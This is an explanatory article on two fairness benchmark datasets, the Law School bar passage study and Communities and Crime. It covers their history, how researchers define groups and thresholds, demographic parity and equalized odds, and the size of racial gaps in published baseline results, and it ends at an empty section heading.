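# Fairness tests on the Law School and Communities and Crime datasets: how large the group gaps are, why they arise and what the tests show

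## What are the two datasets, and what does it mean for a prediction to be fair?

The Law School data and the Communities and Crime data are public American datasets that researchers use to test methods for fair prediction. The Law School data come from a study of students who entered law school in the autumn of 1991. Researchers use them to predict first-year grades or success in the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. The Communities and Crime data combine census figures, police data and crime reports for 1,994 places in the United States, and researchers use them to predict the number of violent crimes per head. Outcomes differ between racial groups in the first dataset and between places with different racial make-up in the second. A model trained on such records will usually reproduce the difference in its predictions. Researchers in algorithmic fairness try to say when that is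 objectionable, how to measure it and what is lost by removing it.

The Law School dataset came out of an argument about affirmative action, and the Communities and Crime dataset came out of an attempt to help police departments learn from one another. Neither was collected to test whether predictions are fair.

### The bar passage study

Students enter American law schools with a college degree, study for about three years, and must then pass a state's bar exam to practise law there. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), a nonprofit whose members are law schools, produces the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which schools use to compare applicants.

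Historically white law schools enrolled very few students of colour before the late 1960s. Most of their affirmative action programmes date from the two or three years after the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Twenty years later, critics argued that these programmes had failed because most of the students they brought in either flunked out or could not pass the bar. In his introduction to Wightman's *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study* (1998), Henry Ramsey Jr., a retired judge who chaired the study's advisory group, recalled that the critics relied almost entirely on anecdote and the defenders had no national figures to answer them with. Most boards of bar examiners would not release results to outsiders. In 1988, a New York legal newspaper wrote of a common assumption that roughly 30 percent of minority candidates passed at the first attempt. Applicants of colour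 were also rumoured to have begun doubting whether a legal education was worth the time and money.

In 1989 the trustees of the Law School Admission Council (LSAC) agreed to pay for a national study recommended by its Minority Affairs Committee. Linda Wightman, then the council's vice president for test development and research, led the study. Ramsey openly sided with the defenders of affirmative action, but Wightman credits him with a commitment to publish the findings whatever they might be. Data collection lasted until 1996 and cost four million dollars, according to *A Forked River Runs Through Law School* (Clydesdale, 2004).

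Wightman invited the 172 law schools on the US mainland approved by the American Bar Association, and 163 agreed to take part. (Clydesdale gives the number of participating schools as 172, but that is the number invited.) About 40,000 students entered law school that autumn. Of these, 29,234 filled in a questionnaire at the start of their first year, and 27,478 also signed a form that let the researchers obtain their grades and bar results. By the end of the study 24,814 of them had graduated, and Wightman had bar results for 23,103. Students who left law school without a degree have no bar results. A smaller group of 6,758 students, drawn from 90 schools and chosen to include as many minority students as white students, received three further questionnaires in later years.

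The entry questionnaire covered family background, aspirations, finances and responsibilities, and students reported their own race on it. Fairness researchers mostly use a few columns. Two of these, the LSAT score and the undergraduate grade-point average (GPA), are credentials from before law school. LSAT scores at that time ran from 10 to 48. GPA is the mean of a student's college grades, on a scale that normally ends at 4.

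Another column records which of six clusters the school belongs to. Wightman used a statistical procedure to group the schools by size, tuition, selectivity, student-faculty ratio, share of minority students, and the median LSAT score and GPA of enrolled students. Later papers generally call the cluster a school's tier, although it is not strictly a rank, since it also reflects tuition and size. Median LSAT scores average 42 in the most selective cluster, where minority students make up 20 percent of enrolment, and 29 in the cluster with the lowest scores, where they make up 58 percent.

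Many researchers treat the first-year grade as the outcome to predict. Law schools grade on different scales, so the LSAC put each school's grades on a common one. A student at the average for the study's participants in his or her own school gets 0, and a student one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above that average gets 1, so a 0 looks the same whether it comes from a highly selective school or an unselective one. Wightman corrected for this in her own analysis of final law school grades. She predicted every student's standardised grade from the LSAT score and college GPA, averaged the predictions within each school, and added that average to each grade from the school. But the public data, as Clydesdale explains, contain only grades relative to classmates, and the LSAC destroyed the links to individual schools and states before releasing them. A model that predicts the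 public first-year grade therefore predicts a student's standing among classmates, which is narrower than the student's knowledge of law.

The study distinguished between passing the bar exam on the first attempt and eventually passing it, over as many as five attempts. Thirty-six of 50 jurisdictions supplied results. For the other 14, Wightman relied on law schools and on published lists that named only those who passed. A list was the only source for 967 graduates, and she judged the resulting error to be small.

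The rumours were badly wrong. Of the 23,086 examinees in Wightman's main count, 94.8 percent eventually passed, including 84.7 percent of examinees of colour, though first-attempt rates were lower. Because the overall pass rate is so high, a program that predicts "pass" for every examinee is right about 95 percent of the time, even though it has learned nothing.

### The Communities and Crime data

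Michael Redmond, a computer scientist at La Salle University in Philadelphia, and Alok Baveja of Rutgers University came to crime figures through their work on police management. Police departments already used information technology, but mostly for tactical purposes. In Baveja and Redmond's *Can Information Technology Enable Police Departments to Think Strategically?*, a senior officer in upstate New York complains of "drowning in a blitz of day-to-day problems". Redmond and Baveja proposed a program called the Crime Similarity System, which they described in *A data-driven software tool for enabling cooperative information sharing among police departments* (2002). It compares cities by their socioeconomic, crime and enforcement profiles and lists the communities most like a given one, so that the police there know whose experience might help them.

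The police departments of Camden, New Jersey, and Philadelphia supported the work. Law enforcement officials and academics in criminal justice, geography and public policy helped to choose the factors, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research. In July 2009 Redmond gave a related table to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive at the University of California, Irvine. This table had more columns than the one used for the police software and was scaled differently. Redmond's accompanying notes, *Communities and Crime Data Set* (2009), list no published results that used it.

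Redmond combined three sources:

- the 1990 census, for income, age, family structure, housing, immigration and racial composition;
- a 1990 federal survey of police departments known as LEMAS (Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics), for staffing, budgets and the racial make-up of the force;
- the FBI's Uniform Crime Reports for 1995, for the crimes themselves.

The target is the total number of murders, rapes, robberies and assaults divided by population. Redmond left out places with missing rape counts, many of them in the Midwest. He kept 122 columns as predictors. A column needed only a plausible connection to crime to be included, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page *Communities and Crime* (2009), so its presence is not evidence that it causes crime.

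In practice, researchers discard most of the policing figures. The federal survey that supplied them covered departments with at least 100 officers and only a sample of smaller ones, so nearly all its columns are blank for 1,675 of the 1,994 communities. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, follow earlier papers in deleting all 25 columns with gaps. The table was created to help police departments, but after this step it contains mainly census figures and a crime rate, with almost nothing about police.

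Redmond also rescaled every column to run from 0 to 1. Within a column, twice the value still means roughly twice the quantity, except that anything more than three standard deviations above the mean becomes 1. Values can't be compared across columns, because a 0.4 for white income and a 0.4 for black income are different sums of money. The crime column is skewed, with a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.15, because most places report little violence and a few report a great deal.

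Each row of the Communities and Crime dataset describes a place, and the data contain no records of individual people, whether offenders, victims or suspects. The racial columns give each group's share of residents, so the data do not show who committed the crimes in a town with many black residents and a high crime rate. An ordinary average across rows gives a small town the same weight as a large city.

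According to Le Quy and colleagues, researchers usually put a community in the "black" group if its rescaled share of black residents exceeds 0.06. That value is the median, so it splits the communities nearly in half, into groups of 1,038 and 956. Since the rescaling preserves ratios and no town can be more than 100 percent black, 0.06 corresponds to a black population of at most about 6 percent. Le Quy and colleagues nevertheless describe the communities above the threshold as "dominated" by black people. Many of them must have a large white majority, so a fairness result for the "black" group also covers those places.

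### Predictions and two standards of fairness

A predictive model uses the features of a case, such as an LSAT score and a college GPA, to predict a target. If the target is a number, like a first-year grade or a crime rate, the task is regression. Researchers usually score regression models by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. If the target is a category, like passing or failing the bar, the task is classification. Researchers can turn a regression task into a classification task by choosing a cut-off. Le Quy and colleagues label a community "high-crime" if its rescaled crime rate exceeds 0.7, as it does in 122 communities, and then predict that label.

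Researchers compare predictions across groups defined by a protected attribute, which is usually race in both datasets. Le Quy and colleagues note that computer scientists alone have proposed more than 20 measures of fairness, and that none suits every situation. Two of these measures recur in work on these datasets.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires that predictions have the same distribution in every group. A classifier meets this condition if it predicts "pass" for the same share of each group. For numerical predictions, the whole distribution must match, not just the average. A model that predicts grades of −1 and +1 for the two members of one group and 0 for both members of another violates parity, even though both groups average 0.

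Equalized odds requires that, among people with the same true outcome, predictions have the same distribution in every group. A classifier satisfies it when people who will pass have the same chance of being predicted to pass in every group, and people who will fail also have the same chance of being predicted to pass in every group. Le Quy and colleagues measure the violation by adding the differences between groups in these two chances, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score.

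An example with made-up numbers shows how the standards differ. Groups A and B each have 100 bar candidates. In group A, 80 candidates have high LSAT scores and 20 have low scores, and in group B, 40 have high scores and 60 have low scores. In both groups, 90 percent of high scorers and 40 percent of low scorers pass the bar. So 80 members of A pass (72 high scorers and 8 low scorers), and 60 members of B pass (36 high scorers and 24 low scorers). The disparity in outcomes is 20 percentage points.

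Three ways of predicting who will pass give the following results, with group A first in each cell.

| Rule | Share predicted to pass | Of those who pass, share predicted to pass | Of those who fail, share predicted to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pass" for every high scorer | 80%, 40% | 90%, 60% | 40%, 10% |
| "Pass" for 60 people in each group, highest scores first | 60%, 60% | 67.5%, 73.3% | 30%, 40% |
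| Perfect foresight | 80%, 60% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |

The first rule does not use group membership, and it fails both standards. The disparity in its predictions is 40 points, twice the disparity in outcomes, because a yes-or-no rule rounds a 90 percent chance up to 100 and a 40 percent chance down to 0. A model that output the chances themselves would average 80 percent for A and 60 percent for B, matching the 20-point disparity in outcomes. The first rule's equalized-odds violation is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

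The quota in the second row achieves demographic parity, but only by passing over 20 high scorers in A and choosing 20 low scorers in B. It still misses equalized odds, though by much less than the first rule. Perfect foresight satisfies equalized odds, but its predictions differ between the groups by the full 20 points.

No cleverer rule escapes the conflict. Let t be the share of true passers, and f the share of true failers, for whom a model predicts "pass". Under equalized odds t and f are the same in both groups. In a group whose real pass rate is p, the model then predicts "pass" for a share t·p + f·(1 − p), and subtracting one group from the other gives

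disparity in predictions = (t − f) × disparity in outcomes.

If the groups' pass rates differ, the left side is zero only when t equals f, meaning the model predicts "pass" as often for those who fail as for those who pass. A useful classifier therefore cannot satisfy both standards on such data.

The choice between demographic parity and equalized odds depends largely on how far one trusts the recorded outcome. The common complaint about demographic parity, which Le Quy and colleagues repeat, is that it ignores the actual outcome, so even a perfect prediction can count as unfair. Equalized odds uses the recorded outcome but treats it as correct, so any fault in the record also affects the test. If a grade or a crime count already reflects unequal treatment, a model can predict it perfectly and have an equalized odds violation of 0 while reproducing that unequal treatment.

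### Group confounding

In the example above, group membership does not help predict who passes once the LSAT score is known, because high scorers pass at the same rate in A and B, and so do low scorers. The 20-point gap in pass rates arises entirely because A has more high scorers. Group confounding is a statistical association like this one between group membership and the features that predict the outcome, whatever its cause. Both real datasets contain such associations, though they are seldom as clear-cut.

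Group confounding is broader than what most of statistics calls confounding, where a confounder is typically a common cause of the two things being compared. For example, an industrial city may have drawn black workers in one decade and lost its factories in another, and this history would have affected both its racial make-up and its present unemployment. Group confounding includes such cases, but it also includes features that lie on the path from group to outcome. If black children attend worse schools because of segregation and later score lower on the LSAT as a result, the score is one of the means by which race affects the bar result, and a statistician would ordinarily call it a mediator.

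The counts of high and low scorers in A and B could be the same under either explanation, so the table alone isn't enough to determine which is right. The difference can still matter morally. A defender of the score-based rule will say that the LSAT accounts for the gap, since people with equal scores fare equally well. A critic will reply that if the scores differ because the schooling did, this only describes how the disadvantage came about. That reply is much weaker if the gap has a common cause and the group itself had no effect. Places are more complicated because people move, so a town's crime rate may well affect its racial make-up, whereas a student's exam result does not affect their race.

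Le Quy and colleagues look for such ties with Bayesian networks. A program learns these diagrams from the data, linking columns that depend on each other statistically. If any chain of links leads from the protected attribute to the outcome, they infer that the dataset is biased with respect to that attribute. This inference is hasty, because a learned network shows dependence but not what produced it, and because they required in advance that the outcome sit at the end of the chain.

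Group confounding also explains why deleting the race column is rarely enough to make predictions fair. A feature strongly correlated with race can stand in for the missing column as a proxy. The standard example is the ZIP code (the American postal code), because neighbourhoods differ so much in racial composition. Le Quy and colleagues warn that also removing every feature correlated with race may leave little to predict with.

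### How fairness researchers took up the datasets

Fairness researchers used the crime data first. Calders and colleagues had used them by 2013 in a paper that Le Quy and colleagues cite for its treatment of the missing columns. The earliest Law School papers on the list compiled by Fabris and colleagues date from 2017, including work by Berk and colleagues and by Kusner and colleagues. That list covers selected conferences and workshops from 2014 onwards, so it may miss earlier uses of the data.

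Fabris and colleagues examined 558 fairness articles, up to June 2021, and found that 26 used the Communities and Crime data and 17 used the Law School data. The two datasets ranked fourth and sixth in popularity, while the most popular, a census extract on income called Adult, was used in 118 articles. They are particularly useful for regression because they offer a numerical target together with information on race, whereas most popular fairness datasets have a yes-or-no target. All four of the fair-regression papers that Fabris and colleagues list for the Law School data also appear on their list for Communities and Crime, which is why results on the two are often reported together.

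Researchers still use the Law School data despite its age, partly because no newer dataset has replaced it. *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System* (2015) noted that there had been no comparable nationwide study with individual records since. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) still trains models on the class of 1991, with first-year GPA as the main target and bar passage as an alternative. However, datasets called "Law School" do not always contain the same records. There are several reduced versions of the bar passage study, and *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) uses the name for a different dataset of more than 100,000 applications to 25 law schools between 2005 and 2007.

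## How large are the gaps, and how much depends on the definitions?

A paper that reports a racial gap on the Law School data may use 2,700 students or 22,407, and its target may be a bar result, a first-year law school grade or a college grade. Researchers who use the Communities and Crime data mostly work with the same 1,994 rows, but they differ on which communities form the protected group and how much violence makes a community "high-crime". Each of these choices affects how large the gap looks.

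### Versions of the Law School data

The law school records in these papers all appear to come from Wightman's bar passage study, but the number of students varies. Le Quy and colleagues use a file of 20,798 students and 12 columns to predict whether each student passed the bar exam on the first attempt. Papers on regression usually predict a grade. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) and *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) each use 20,649 students. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) uses 22,342, while *FairReweighing* (2025) and *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* (2025) each use 22,407. *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) uses only 2,700. None of the counts equals Wightman's 23,086 examinees, presumably because researchers drop students with missing values and do not all drop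 the same ones.

| Paper | Students | Target | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Quy and colleagues | 20,798 | Bar passage, first attempt | 84.1% white, 15.9% non-white |
| *Fair Regression* | 20,649 | "GPA", scaled to 0–1 | White, non-white |
| Generali Lince and colleagues | 20,649 | First-year law grade, by their description | 84.6% white, 15.4% non-white |
| *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* | 22,342 | "GPA", scaled to 0–1 | 92.4% white, 7.6% non-white |
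| *FairReweighing* | 22,407 | First-year law grade | By race, and separately by gender |
| *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* | 22,407 | Undergraduate GPA | Black, white |
| *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* | 2,700 | "GPA" | Black, non-black |

Three of the papers call the target "GPA", which could mean either the student's college average or their standardised first-year law school grade. The racial gap need not be the same in both. *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* specifies the college average as its target. Its predictors include whether the student eventually passed the bar, which happens at least three years after the last college grade. The task works as well as any other for testing an algorithm, but nobody needs to predict college grades from a later bar result.

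The group columns also differ between papers. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* counts 1,701 non-white students out of 22,342. If about 84 percent of the students were white, there would be more than 3,500 non-white students, about twice as many. The paper's file has about 1,500 more students than the one Le Quy and colleagues use, but about 3,150 more white students, so its white group probably includes some students whom other papers treat as non-white. This could narrow or widen the gap. Moving minority students into the white group pulls that group's average towards theirs, but if the students who remain in the non-white group have the lowest grades, the gap widens.

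Several papers mislabel these records as admission data, perhaps because the Law School Admission Council ran the study. Le Quy and colleagues write that the dataset contains law school admission records, and Generali Lince and colleagues call it "Law School Admissions". But everyone in the bar passage study had already enrolled, so the data contain no rejected applicants and no admission decision to predict. *Fair Normalizing Flows* uses a separate set of applications, which is real admission data.

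*FairReweighing* is a borderline case. It predicts the first-year grade and then describes a hypothetical school that uses the prediction to decide whom to admit. A school could do that, but the model would have been trained only on students whom some school had accepted, and would have to extrapolate to applicants whom every school had rejected.

### What the community thresholds mean in raw figures

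Thresholds such as 0.06 and 0.7 are hard to interpret because they refer to Redmond's rescaled columns. A second file, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011), makes it possible to convert them back. It gives raw figures for 2,215 communities, 221 of which have no violent crime rate. The rescaled table has 1,994 rows, the same as the number of communities that remain, so the two files almost certainly describe the same places.

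In the raw file, black residents make up 9.3 percent of the average community, with a standard deviation of 14.2 percentage points. Rescaled values reach their maximum of 1 at three standard deviations above the mean, here about 9.3 + 3 × 14.2 = 52 percent, so multiplying a rescaled black share by 52 gives the raw percentage. The means are consistent with this, since 9.3 divided by 52 is 0.18, the mean the repository lists for the rescaled column. The same conversion works for violent crime, which has a mean of 589 crimes per 100,000 residents and a standard deviation of 615.

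| Column | Rescaled value | Approximate raw value |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of residents | 0.06 | 3% |
| Black share of residents | 0.50 | 26% |
| Black share of residents | 1.00 | 52% or more |
| Violent crimes per 100,000 | 0.28 (70th percentile) | 670 |
| Violent crimes per 100,000 | 0.70 | 1,700 |
| Violent crimes per 100,000 | 1.00 | 2,430 or more |

The communities that Le Quy and colleagues describe as "dominated" by black people are those where at least about 3 percent of residents are black. In a community of median size, with about 23,000 people, that is about 700 residents. The threshold is a third of the average black share across all the communities. The group must include communities exactly at the median of 0.06, because it has 1,038 members and no more than half of the 1,994 communities, or 997, can lie above the median. More accurate names for the two groups would be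 "communities with some black residents" and "communities with almost none".

A cut-off of 0.5 on the same column corresponds to a population that is about 26 percent black, though it could be mistaken for a majority. Because of the ceiling, the rescaled column can't distinguish communities that are 55 percent black from those that are 95 percent black.

Other papers use different cut-offs. *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* classes 219 communities as protected and 1,775 as unprotected, so its protected group is about a fifth the size of the one in the survey. The R package fairml uses no cut-off and follows Komiyama and colleagues (2018) in treating the black share and the foreign-born share as two continuous protected attributes. Its version of Redmond's table has 1,969 rows and 104 columns.

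Generali Lince and colleagues label each community white or non-white by its largest racial group, following the experiments in Taturyan and colleagues' *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024). This method is reliable only with raw percentages. Generali Lince and colleagues describe a dataset of 1,994 communities and 128 features, which matches the rescaled table, whose columns are on different scales. The raw Asian share averages 2.7 percent with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so its rescaled value reaches 1.00 at about 16 percent. The rescaled white share runs from 0 at about 35 percent to 1 at nearly 100 percent. A town that is 80 percent white and 16 percent Asian would score about 0.7 for white and 1.0 for Asian, and a program that picked the larger number would label it non-white. In a town with only black and white residents, the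 label would change to non-white at about 29 percent black. If the comparison used these columns, the "non-white" group includes many communities with a clear white majority.

"High crime" is similarly ambiguous. Le Quy and colleagues credit their cut-off of 0.7 on the rescaled crime rate to Kearns and colleagues (2018). It corresponds to about 1,700 violent crimes per 100,000 residents, or nearly 400 a year in a community of median size. The raw file supports this conversion, since 118 of its communities are above 1,700, close to the 122 that the rescaled cut-off selects.

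A cut-off at the 70th percentile instead selects the top 30 percent of communities, about 598, and begins at about 670 crimes per 100,000, not far above the mean of 589. Classifiers trained on the two definitions of high crime solve different problems, even though the definitions sound similar. The rarer label is much harder to test because so few communities have it.

### Gaps in the recorded outcomes

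In the version of the Law School dataset that Le Quy and colleagues use, 92.1 percent of the 17,491 white students passed the bar, compared with 72.3 percent of the 3,307 non-white students. The gap of 19.8 percentage points is large, though the non-white pass rate is still far above the rumoured 30 percent.

These are first-attempt results. Counting later attempts narrows the gap in pass rates but increases the ratio between failure rates. In Wightman's count, 84.7 percent of examinees of colour eventually passed. If they made up about 16 percent of her sample, as they do in the survey's file, her overall rate of 94.8 percent implies about 97 percent for white examinees. The gap in pass rates then shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. However, non-white students were 3.5 times as likely as white students to fail the first time (27.7 percent against 7.9 percent) and more than 4 times as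 likely never to pass (15.3 percent against about 3.3 percent), because retaking the exam reduced the failure rate by a larger proportion for white students.

For the Communities and Crime dataset, Le Quy and colleagues report that 115 of the 122 high-crime communities, or 94.3 percent, belong to the black group. The bar exam figures give the share of each racial group that passed, so they can't be compared directly with this percentage. Calculated by group, 11.1 percent of the communities in the black group are high-crime (115 of 1,038), compared with 0.7 percent of the others (7 of 956).

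The shares of high-crime communities in the two groups differ by 10.4 percentage points, about half the gap in bar passage. The ratio between those shares is about 15 to 1, far greater than any ratio in the law data. Nearly nine in ten communities in the black group are not high-crime.

The association between race and crime can also be measured without setting a threshold for either. Across communities, the black share of residents has a correlation of 0.63 with the violent crime rate, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Squaring this gives about 0.4, so a straight line based on the black share alone would account for about 40 percent of the variation in crime rates between communities. Much of this association could be due to other variables in the dataset that vary with the black share.

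### A baseline classifier

Le Quy and colleagues provide a baseline for later studies. They trained a logistic regression, a standard model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, on 70 percent of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 30 percent. They split each dataset only once, so they give no estimate of how much the results would vary with a different split.

On the law data, the model is right 90.7 percent of the time. Because 89.0 percent of the students passed, predicting "pass" for everyone would have been only 1.7 points less accurate, a difference of about 110 students in a test set of 6,240. The improvement is this small even though the file includes first-year and third-year law school grades as well as the credentials students had before they enrolled.

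Balanced accuracy is more informative here. It averages the model's accuracy on students who pass and its accuracy on students who fail, so a model that predicts "pass" for everyone scores 0.5. The logistic regression scores 0.626 because it correctly classifies nearly all of the students who pass but only about 27 percent of those who fail.

The model's mistakes differ greatly by group. Among students who passed, it wrongly predicted failure for 9.0 percent of non-white students and 0.5 percent of white students. Among students who failed, it wrongly predicted a pass for 47 percent of non-white students and 89 percent of white students. Adding the two differences gives an equalized-odds violation of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 2, most of which comes from the students who failed.

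The errors harm different groups depending on how a school uses the predictions. If it offers extra teaching to students predicted to fail, most of the white students who need help won't get it. If it rejects those students instead, it will turn away a far larger share of the non-white students who would have passed than of the white students who would have passed.

The share of students predicted to pass is 19.4 percentage points higher among white students than among non-white students. This gap is almost exactly as large as the gap in actual outcomes, but the model misclassifies students in the two groups at very different rates.

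Le Quy and colleagues also compare the groups using ABROCA, the area between two curves, one for each group. Each curve shows, for every possible cut-off on the model's score, the share of passing students the model correctly identifies and the share of failing students it wrongly counts as passing. For the law data, the area is only 0.03 out of a possible 1, so the model is about equally good at ranking students within each group. The big differences in error rates arise because the model scores non-white students lower on average and then applies one cut-off to everyone.

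On the crime data, the model's accuracy is 96.8 percent, while predicting "low crime" for every community would be right 93.9 percent of the time across the whole dataset. The improvement is larger than on the law data, but it comes from very few cases. The test set has 599 communities, so 96.83 percent accuracy means 19 errors. This and the other published rates are enough to work out the counts. There were 27 high-crime communities, 25 in one group and 2 in the other. The model found 11 of the 25 and neither of the 2. It also wrongly flagged 3 low-crime communities, all in the group with 25 high-crime communities.

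This reconstruction exposes an apparent slip in the survey. Le Quy and colleagues print the detection rate of 44 percent, which is 11 out of 25, in the column for the unprotected group, and the rate of zero in the column for the protected group. But the whole dataset has only 7 high-crime communities outside the black group, so the 25 must belong to the black group, which the survey treats as protected. The two columns look swapped. A reader who took them at face value would conclude that the model misses every high-crime community in the black group, when it actually misses every one in the other group. (One more figure fails to fit. The counts imply that the model flagged 14 of 303 communities in the black group and none of the other 296, a disparity of 0.046, whereas the survey prints 0.040.)

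The swap doesn't affect the equalized-odds violation of 0.45, since that adds absolute differences, but the small numbers do affect it. Almost all of the 0.45 is the difference between finding 11 of 25 communities and finding 0 of 2. If the model had found one of those two, the violation would have been 0.07, and if it had found both, 0.57. The survey lists Communities and Crime as third-worst of its 15 datasets on equalized odds, and one more correct prediction would have moved it to seventh. The law result is much more reliable, because a random 30 percent of that file should contain about 275 non-white students who failed.

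### Two distances between groups of predictions

A cut-off such as 0.7 discards most of the information in a numerical prediction. Papers on fair regression therefore compare the groups' full distributions of predictions, usually with one or both of two distance measures.

The Wasserstein-2 distance (W2) is the root-mean-square distance that predictions must move for one group's distribution to match the other's. To compute it for two groups of equal size, sort the predictions in each group, pair the lowest with the lowest, the next with the next and so on, square the difference within each pair, average the squares and take the square root. For groups of different sizes, pair the predictions at equal percentiles instead. Writing Q_A(t) for the prediction at percentile t in group A, and Q_B(t) for its counterpart in group B,

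W2² = average over all t of (Q_A(t) − Q_B(t))².

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (KS) is the largest difference between the two groups' cumulative distributions. Writing F_A(y) for the share of group A with a prediction of y or less,

KS = largest value of |F_A(y) − F_B(y)| over all y.

Suppose a model predicts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 for the three members of group A, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for the three in group B. The paired differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. Their squares average 0.07, and W2 is the square root of that, 0.26. This is slightly more than the difference between the group averages, 0.23, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest difference. The shares of the two groups at or below any cut-off differ by either a third or zero, so KS, the largest such difference, is 0.33.

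If an institution selects everyone whose prediction exceeds some cut-off, KS is the largest difference in selection rates between groups that any cut-off could produce. Demographic parity holds exactly when KS is 0, or equivalently when W2 is 0.

When parity fails, one of the two distances can be large while the other is small. If a model predicts 0.50 for everyone in group A and 0.49 for everyone in group B, KS is 1, its maximum, because a cut-off between the two values would select all of one group and none of the other. W2 is only 0.01. Multiplying every prediction by 100 multiplies W2 by 100 but leaves KS unchanged. W2 values for grades and for crime rates are therefore in different units and not directly comparable.

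### Gaps in predictions before any correction

Generali Lince and colleagues measured both distances on both datasets as a baseline for methods that reduce these distances. They trained an ordinary linear regression on 80 percent of the records, measured the distances on the other 20 percent, and averaged the results over 10 random splits. They computed KS on a grid of 50 bins, which can slightly understate the true maximum.

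For the linear model, W2 is 0.028 on the law data and 0.310 on the crime data, and KS is 0.278 and 0.617. This means that the shares of white and non-white students with predicted grades above a given cut-off differ by up to about 28 percentage points. For communities, the largest gap is about 62 points. The crime figures are less certain because each test set has only about 400 communities. The standard deviation of KS across the splits is 0.065 for crime and 0.013 for law.

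The gap in the crime data is 11 times as large as the gap in the law data when measured by W2, but a little over twice as large when measured by KS. The discrepancy comes mostly from the units, and dividing W2 by a measure of spread in the same units removes it.

One candidate is the spread of the model's own predictions, which Generali Lince and colleagues do not list but which readers can estimate. Someone who predicts the average for every case has a mean squared error (MSE) equal to the variance of the target. For a least-squares model, that variance divides into the variance of the predictions and the error that remains, so

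spread of predictions ≈ √(MSE of the constant prediction − MSE of the model).

For law, the constant prediction has an MSE of 0.0101 and the linear model has 0.009, so the spread is √(0.0101 − 0.009), or 0.033. For crime, the figures are 0.055 and 0.022, so the spread is √(0.055 − 0.022), or 0.18. Dividing W2 by these spreads gives 0.84 for law and 1.7 for crime. This reduces the elevenfold difference in W2 between the datasets to about twofold, in line with KS.

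Another candidate is the spread of the actual outcomes (the square root of the constant prediction's MSE), which is 0.10 for law and 0.23 for crime.

| Measure of the gap in linear predictions | Law School | Communities and Crime | Crime divided by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| W2, as published | 0.028 | 0.310 | 11 |
| W2 divided by spread of outcomes | 0.28 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| W2 divided by spread of predictions | 0.84 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
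| KS | 0.278 | 0.617 | 2.2 |

The two adjusted figures for law differ so much because the model explains only about a tenth of the variance in grades, compared with three-fifths of the variance in crime rates. A model with weak predictors gives everyone a prediction close to the average, which also keeps the groups' predictions close together. Dividing the gap by the spread of outcomes compares it with real differences between students or communities, and on that measure the law gap is modest. Dividing by the spread of predictions compares the gap with how much the model's predictions vary. This second measure is better for an institution that ranks people by their predictions, because a ranking ignores how far apart the scores are.

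The twofold figure is somewhat uncertain because it depends on a small difference between two rounded numbers. A published MSE of 0.009 could be from 0.0085 to 0.0095, and the ratio between the datasets falls from about 2.4 to 1.5 over that range. In an appendix, Generali Lince and colleagues give the law model's error as "around 0.010", which would mean the predictions had almost no spread. The ratio that uses the spread of outcomes doesn't have this weakness, and neither does KS.

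The choice of model also matters. Generali Lince and colleagues repeated the measurements with random forests and gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees. On the law data, W2 barely changed, at 0.026 for both, but KS fell from 0.278 to 0.209 with random forests and 0.184 with gradient boosting. On the crime data, KS stayed between 0.617 and 0.644 for all three models. The crime gap measured by KS is therefore between 2.2 and 3.4 times the law gap, depending on the model. The crime gap is larger on every measure, but far less than 11 times larger once differences in units are removed.

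### Which grade is it?

The published figures also raise a doubt about the law target. Generali Lince and colleagues write that they predict the standardised first-year grade and that they scaled every target to run from −1 to 1. In the file that Le Quy and colleagues describe, this grade ranges from −3.35 to 3.48, and its standard deviation is about 1 because it is standardised. Scaling it to run from −1 to 1 means dividing by about 3.4, which would give a standard deviation of 0.29 and a variance of about 0.086. But the constant prediction's MSE, which should equal the variance, is 0.0101, less than an eighth of that. Scaling the grade to run from 0 to 1 would give a variance of about 0.021, still about twice the reported MSE.

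The college average fits much better. Generali Lince and colleagues follow the experimental protocol of Taturyan and colleagues, who describe their law target as a GPA from 0 to 4, normalised to between 0 and 1. A variance of 0.0101 on the normalised scale corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.40 grade points, which is plausible for college averages that range from 1.5 to 4.0. The law results therefore probably concern students' grades from before law school. If so, they don't directly show how well a model predicts first-year performance, or how far apart its predictions for the groups are.

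The crime results don't match the stated scaling either, though here the target is not in doubt. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists a standard deviation of 0.23 for the crime column on its original scale from 0 to 1. That gives a variance of 0.053, close to the constant prediction's MSE of 0.055. Rescaling the column to run from −1 to 1 would have quadrupled the variance to about 0.21.

These discrepancies don't change KS or the adjusted W2 figures, because W2 and the MSE for each dataset are presumably in the same units, but they do affect any conversion into everyday terms. If the law target is a college grade point average divided by 4, a W2 of 0.028 is about 0.11 of a grade point. For crime, a W2 of 0.310 is about 750 violent crimes per 100,000 residents, which is more than the average community's violent crime rate.

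## Why do grades and bar results differ between racial groups of law students?

Black examinees in the bar passage study had entered law school with an average LSAT score of 29.4, on a scale from 10 to 48, and an average college GPA of 2.90. White examinees averaged 37.5 and 3.26. Wightman also found a gap of more than one standard deviation between the two groups' final law school grades. Lower scores on entry explain part of the gap in grades and bar results, and researchers disagree about the rest. Some of the disagreement arises because law schools grade students against their classmates, and because many schools considered race in admissions.

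### How much do entering credentials explain?

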